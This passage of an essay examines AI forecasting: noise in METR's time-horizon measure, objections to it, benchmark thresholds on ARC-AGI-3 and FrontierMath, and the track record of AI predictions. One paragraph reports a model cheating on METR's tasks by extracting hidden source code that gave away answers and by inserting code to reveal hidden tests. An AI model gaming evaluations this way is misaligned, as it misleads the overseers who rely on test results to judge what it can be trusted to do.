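METR's estimates become less precise as models approach the limits of its tasks. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5's horizon a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is 11 times the lower bound, a difference of three and a half doublings, or about ten months at 89 days per doubling.

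Opus 4.6 was even harder to measure. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical accident.

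The older set had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique, counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's measured horizon considerably.

METR responded to the shortage by adding longer tasks in January 2026, which changed the trend even though the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This made the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, but the change in tasks would still have moved a forecast of when the horizon reaches a work-month by more than two months.

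Cheating can affect a model's estimated time horizon far more than the choice of tasks does. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Counting such runs as successes rather than failures lengthens the estimated horizon, and METR's estimate for Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how the runs were treated.

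The high and low figures are 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year at 89 days per doubling. The high figure is well over a work-month, and the low one is less than two working days. Counting cheating as failure is natural if the question is what the model can be trusted to do, since an employer gains nothing from an answer obtained by cheating. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so the low figure may understate its ability.

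### Objections to the measure

The psychologist Gary Marcus objects to measuring a task's difficulty by the time it takes people. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praises the care that went into METR's tasks, one of which is a payment-processing program that takes experts nearly 24 hours, but calls the graph's premise flawed. The time a task takes people doesn't always match how hard it is for a machine. A computer can add a thousand numbers almost instantly, while a person would need an hour to do it by hand. Noticing that a colleague is annoyed can be hard for a machine, even though people can do it at a glance.

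METR's best answer is that the relation holds well enough in practice, since models do fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years if each doubling takes 3.6 months. Different fields would therefore reach a threshold of "a month of work" on many different dates.

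Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too unlike real work to be good evidence of whether AI will replace people. METR had listed many of the differences itself. A program scores every task, so the tasks leave little room for judgement. They involve no other agents and rarely require anyone to economise on a limited resource, and mistakes are rarely penalised. METR also found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

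Witkin also complains that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. It thinks their times are probably too long because they are new to each project. But it averages only successful attempts, which may leave out people who struggled for hours and gave up.

If all of METR's task times are wrong by the same factor, the error shifts the date but does not change the doubling time. Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the doubling time too. Suppose that METR's times are right for one-minute tasks but twice the true time for tasks it lists as ten hours. A model that progresses from one to the other appears to have gained 9.2 doublings but has gained only 8.2, so the true doubling time is about 12% longer than the measured one.

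*How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks in the plot's critical range were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which test abilities that developers train their models for. The author worries that the plot follows the fields where developers put in the most effort, so its trend may not hold elsewhere, but doesn't accuse them of targeting it. METR mostly keeps the tasks secret, which stops models from memorising the answers, but developers can still train them on similar problems.

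The tasks METR added in November 2026 partly support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new tests of AI ability and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when nobody can check an answer quickly.

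### Success rates on real research

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI succeeds at their own researchers' tasks. In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared these figures with horizons on METR's scale, which he estimated from the models' scores on a general index of ability. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The estimated METR horizons were 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

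Part of the gap is expected, because an expert may do a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, it only delays a forecast by five doublings, or about a year and a half at 3.6 months each. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would be much worse for forecasts based on METR's trend.

It may be widening at some success rates and not at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of tasks in each range of lengths that agents completed on their own. The last two rows below come from fitting METR's curve to those shares, treating each range as a single length in the middle.

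| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. A curve fitted to two points is crude, and 16-minute tasks lie well outside the range it covers. But the pattern agrees with Naam's finding that progress at 80% was slow. It conflicts with METR's results on its own tasks, where the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at occasionally finishing a long task without becoming much more reliable on short ones. This matters for Kokotajlo's forecast because his requirement for an automated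 coder was an 80% horizon.

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A company could hand over monitoring long before the other work, so no single task length would mark when agents take over the work.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI, to test whether high test scores translate into good work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

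### Crossing the line on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Models that reach the top of one scale can still score near the bottom of a harder test. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. People can solve all of these environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored about half a per cent.

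On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The lower score came from a standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with OpenAI-designed features that manage which information stays available to the model as it works.

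Astra would therefore have both crossed and missed a 90% threshold on the same day. The standard harness is better for comparing models and plotting trend lines. The other harness is better for finding out what is feasible, since customers can also use a model with software made for it. A threshold has to specify the harness in advance, just as a threshold in computing has to specify the kind of arithmetic.

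Either score is a remarkable gain in six months, and it weakens the claim that language models cannot handle unfamiliar problems. But ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI (artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level AI). Hong's results support that caution, because a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

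FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Epoch AI corrected the set in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in September Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, which means researchers can no longer use it to tell whether one leading model is better than another.

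That crossing reflected a real advantage in mathematics, but it didn't carry over to other work. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra's mathematics score of 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index was a record. Its software engineering score was 164, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored lower overall.

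## How thresholds are chosen, and the record of AI predictions

People can cite GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath to argue that human-level AI has nearly arrived, or Hong's tests of real work at Epoch AI to argue that it hasn't. Both results are real, and someone who already has a date in mind can usually find a threshold that the trend line crosses around then. The choice of threshold therefore needs as much scrutiny as the trend line.

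### Many lines, many dates

Almost everything people measure about AI is rising. The forum post *superintelligent ai is possible in the 2020s* treats this as a reason to expect AI soon, since you can "pick pretty much any trend relating to AI & computation" and get the same picture. But it also gives a speaker a lot of freedom in choosing which trend to cite.

A speaker who considers only the price of brain-scale computing can use any of the five brain estimates in Grace's table, Moravec's price or Grace's, fast or slow growth, and 8-bit or 32-bit arithmetic. These choices give 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 dates, and training compute, wages and test scores would add more. If 40 dates fell at random over sixty years, the chance that at least one landed in any given three-year period would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Real dates are not independent, so the figure is only illustrative. Still, one crossing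 near 2030 is weak evidence if nobody knows how many others the speaker passed over. Several crossings near 2030 add less evidence than they seem to, because many of them depend on cheaper computing.

### One threshold, recalculated

The essay that has the largest supercomputers matching the brain between 2031 and 2033 sets its threshold in two ways.

The first estimate is based on heat and, like Carlsmith's limit from physics, starts from the brain's power consumption. The author calculates that adding two 32-bit numbers takes 409 logical operations. Dividing published limits of 2 × 10²² and 10²³ logical operations a second by 409 gives 5 × 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

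The other uses linguistics. If the meaning of each sign, such as a word, depends on its relation to every other sign, then *n* signs have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections. The author squares this number because meanings shift with use, and gets 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

The apparent agreement between the two methods depends on the assumed number of logical operations per FLOP. In an earlier post the author had assumed 200,000, the ratio in a data-centre GPU. With that ratio the two methods disagree by a factor of at least 140, and supercomputers have already crossed the heat threshold. The table changes one choice at a time. It uses the essay's own dates, which imply that meeting a requirement ten times higher takes about three more years.

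| Choice | FLOP/s needed | When the largest supercomputers cross |
|---|---|---|
| The essay's heat method | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²⁰ | 2031 to 2033 |
| Heat, with 200,000 logical operations per FLOP | 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹⁷ | By 2022 to 2024 |
| Heat, with Carlsmith's limit | 10²¹ | About 2035 |
| Linguistics, with half as many signs | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 2027 or 2028 |

Halving the number of signs matters so much because the computing grows with roughly the fourth power of *n*.

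None of this shows that the author worked backwards from a date. The author justified the new ratio by arguing that evolution favours animals that think efficiently, so a brain probably wastes fewer operations than a GPU. The author also treats both results as guesses at an upper limit and says that the software is still missing. But the dates "2031 to 2033" give a reader very little information without the ratio.

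### Telling a bad threshold from an honest one

A speaker may pick a threshold after looking at the date it gives, or move the threshold once AI has crossed it. People may also honestly disagree about what matters, as Moravec and Grace did about the price at which a brain-scale computer becomes worth using. Readers can rarely tell which of these happened from a single forecast, but they can from a series of dated statements.

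Correcting an input can help show whether a forecaster started from the date. Suppose a forecaster has overstated by a factor of ten how much computing a dollar buys. At Grace's rate, correcting the error should move the crossing four years later. If the forecaster then finds a new brain estimate that restores the old date, they probably chose the estimate to fit the date. It is also easier to tell if the forecaster listed the alternative thresholds and wrote down the chosen one before working out the date.

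Comparing when a threshold was changed with when it was crossed helps show whether someone moved it to escape a result. Kokotajlo cut his requirement for an automated coder while models were still far short of it, so he wasn't explaining away a crossing. A change made just after a crossing is more suspicious, but it can be right. If a system passes a test and then fails at ordinary work, the test probably measured the wrong thing. This reason for a change is most convincing from people who said beforehand what work the system should be able to do.

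People who honestly disagree tend to keep their thresholds even when the resulting dates are inconvenient, and they can say what evidence would change their minds.

One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* keeps a record of their changing forecasts in *clarifying how our ai timelines forecasts have changed since*. The forecaster's median date was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. Each change has a stated reason, such as a correction to the group's model. Someone who just wanted an early date would have had little reason to publish the last two. Readers can check whether the reasons fit the changes, though they can't tell from the record whether the forecaster weighed the evidence well.

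### Sceptics who raise the bar

The same checks apply to people who think AI is far away. AI's optimists made chess a threshold, and an objection to it was in print 14 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck. They wrote that the first AI researchers believed anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. They also noted that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. People who said after Deep Blue's win that chess didn't require general intelligence might have seemed to be raising the bar, but their objection can't have begun as an excuse for dismissing that win.

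Sceptics often name an ability as necessary for intelligence without claiming that it is sufficient, so they can consistently ask for something else when a machine acquires it. But if a sceptic expected each of five obstacles to last for decades, and AI overcomes four of them within three years, the sceptic has a poor record of judging how long obstacles last, even though the fifth may still be real.

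Sceptics can word their claims loosely too. Muehlhauser thinks the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI was largely correct. But Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of his day, which made his claims much easier to refute.

People can disagree about whether AI has passed even a fairly precise test. Commenters on *2025 in ai predictions*, part of a yearly series that grades old forecasts, discuss whether AI can "reliably" write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code to a plain-language specification. One thought Claude Opus 4.5 probably could, and noted that 10,000 lines is not much in some languages. To settle the question, they would have to agree on a success rate and on who looks for the bugs.

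### Thirty years away, or just in time

Two informal laws suggest that AI forecasts come from psychology rather than evidence. One of them, Platt's law, dates from the 1980s and holds that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years away. Astral Codex Ten notes that the law isn't exact.

Yudkowsky used Platt's law against Cotra, whose 2020 report centred on about 2050. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he jokes about the adjustable inputs that let her model produce a figure so close to thirty years. Karnofsky answers in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the comparison does little to undermine the report. Karnofsky's argument is stronger, because the model's structure didn't force a thirty-year answer. When Crox put newer growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, it gave 2030. Cotra could still have favoured inputs that gave a comfortable answer.

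Few forecasters now say the breakthrough is thirty years away. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that the dates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A commenter on *the case for agi by 2030* suspects that the heads of technology companies follow a shorter version of Platt's law, updating their predictions so that the breakthrough is always the same distance away.

A predicted date for AI can keep receding without the forecaster being biased. Someone who gives AI a 2.3% chance of arriving in any year, whatever has happened so far, will always put the median thirty years away. A threshold forecaster can't use this defence. If the measured quantity is moving as predicted, the crossing should get a year closer every year. If the crossing stays thirty years away, either the trend has slowed or the forecaster has moved the threshold.

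The Maes-Garreau law holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive at the end of their own lifetimes, just in time for them to benefit. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine Wired, proposed it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to a survey by Maes of people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates reportedly matched the years the predictors would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data. Kelly learned of the survey through the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

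### Ninety-five dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested both patterns. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

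The data do not support the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 20% would do so by chance if the gaps between the two dates were spread evenly over fifty years. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between predictors' ages and how long they expected AI to take (−0.017), whereas the law implies that older people should expect AI much sooner. It notes that the law may still hold for predictions about copying minds, which could save the predictor from death more directly than human-level AI would.

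The weaker claim that many people expect AI within their lifetimes is true, but it is little evidence of wishful thinking. A 35-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years can expect to be alive then without hoping that AI will let them escape death.

The predictions fit Platt's law somewhat better, though the most common ones put AI less than thirty years ahead. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead. According to *AI timeline predictions*, excluding predictions of more than 75 years raises that share to 40%, and half of the rest fall between 15 and 30 years. A popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far away to embarrass them during their career.

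Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging result was that experts did no better than non-experts. Of the expert predictions, 21 of 62 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%), and the rest of the two distributions also looked alike. The distribution of 15 predictions that had already failed looked similar too. That last comparison is weak because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, which excludes most long-range forecasts.

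Armstrong and Sotala also criticised the kind of threshold argument they summarised as "Moore's law hence AI". They distinguished grind, which is steady work whose length people can estimate, from insight, such as the proof of a famous conjecture, which nobody can schedule. People who predict AI from computing power assume that building it is grind, so they have to show that no new insight is necessary. Armstrong and Sotala found that people often skipped this step, the sufficiency premise.

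### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts contained an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of on a model or an argument, so Kurzweil, Moravec and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong calculated new figures for four groups.

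| Group | Share 10 to 25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although they are small, and the figures don't show which group is more accurate. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so AGI researchers may have entered the field because they were already optimistic, rather than become optimistic from what they learned there.

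AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes further corrections. The group removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing predictions, leaving 65. The median year was still 2030 by Armstrong's method. AI Impacts' own method records the year by which a person said AI was more likely than not, and it gave a median of thirty years ahead. Platt's law therefore fits the median prediction quite well, but not the individual predictions, which vary widely.

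Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, as Platt's law implies. But most of them were made within twenty years of one another, so there was little time for the predicted dates to move later.

AI Impacts also found that surveys of AI researchers and similar groups tended to give dates about a decade later than public statements by comparable people. People with surprising opinions are more likely to publish them, so published predictions probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

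### What the early optimists said

Muehlhauser also cautions that about 70% of the 65 predictions come from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. People who discuss the future with one another may well settle on similar dates, so the set contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests.

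He also checked the sources of famous failed predictions and found that people often exaggerate what was predicted. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

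Some early forecasts were too optimistic. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, the wait he predicted had grown from 16 years to 24.

Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. Even so, about three in five expected it by 2022.

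After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. The collection has only three predictions from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on threshold arguments that extrapolated computing power towards an estimate for the brain.

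### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions to have a track record, but people disagree about how to score it. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009. Kurzweil later counted 108 predictions in it and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", by which he meant they would come true within a few years. By his count, 94% were correct, or 82% if only the entirely correct ones are included.

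The science journalist John Rennie assessed Kurzweil's predictions much less favourably in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). He thought many of them were too vague to mark right or wrong, so he didn't calculate a score of his own. The blogger Michael Anissimov had listed seven predictions that seemed false, and Rennie examined Kurzweil's defence of several of them.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's defence | Problem |
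|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional chips are common | Many or most chips already use vertical stacking | A 2008 market survey expected them to reach only a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and about 6% of the rest |
| Eyeglasses project images into the eye | Some such displays exist, and he never said they would be common | The prediction needs only a single product to be true |
| People commonly use translation software on phone calls | Smartphone apps appeared at the end of 2009 | An app that has just appeared is hardly in common use |

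Rennie also found that some of Kurzweil's successes were less original than they looked. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that people would use portable computers to reach international networks of information. By 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

Neither man's assessment settles how accurate Kurzweil's predictions were. Kurzweil decided what counted as a prediction and then graded himself, while his critics concentrated on the worst cases. A fair test would need a fixed list of predictions and graders with no stake in the result.

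Kurzweil's date for AI is 2029, and he has bet $20,000 on it with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. Even a fair score for his other predictions would be weak evidence about that date. Many of his gadget predictions extended products that were already on sale, and dozens of them would come true together if he was right that chips would get cheaper. His AI forecast also assumed that researchers would reverse-engineer the human brain, which nobody knew how to do.

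GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025, four years before the date Kurzweil predicted, and its developers did not reverse-engineer a brain to build it. A longer test would be harder, but his date may turn out to be about right even though he was wrong about the method. His forecast of computer prices, which is more relevant to AI than his forecast about eyeglasses, was off by a factor of more than 100.

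### What nobody wrote down

Until human-level AI exists, every prediction of it fails once its date passes, whatever method produced it, so Armstrong and Sotala's 15 expired predictions had to be failures. They show that some people were too optimistic, but not whether a threshold argument forecasts better than a hunch, or whether someone who predicted AI for 2100 had better reasons than the people who predicted earlier dates.

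A threshold forecast is testable if the forecaster states the threshold, when it will be crossed, and how many years without AI after that date would prove the forecast wrong. Few forecasts included all three. Good gave a year and a rough cost, but didn't say what result would count against his reasoning. Moravec gave an amount of computing, a price and a decade, but didn't say how many years of cheap hardware without human-level AI would prove him wrong.

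Narrower forecasts are easier to score. Levermore (2023) scored a 2016 survey in which experts had estimated when AI would reach particular milestones. He judged that AI had progressed faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. But the experts gave only dates and probabilities, so their errors don't show whether any threshold was in the wrong place. The 1990 chess forecast was much better for testing a threshold, because it specified an opponent, a machine speed and an earliest year that anyone could check.
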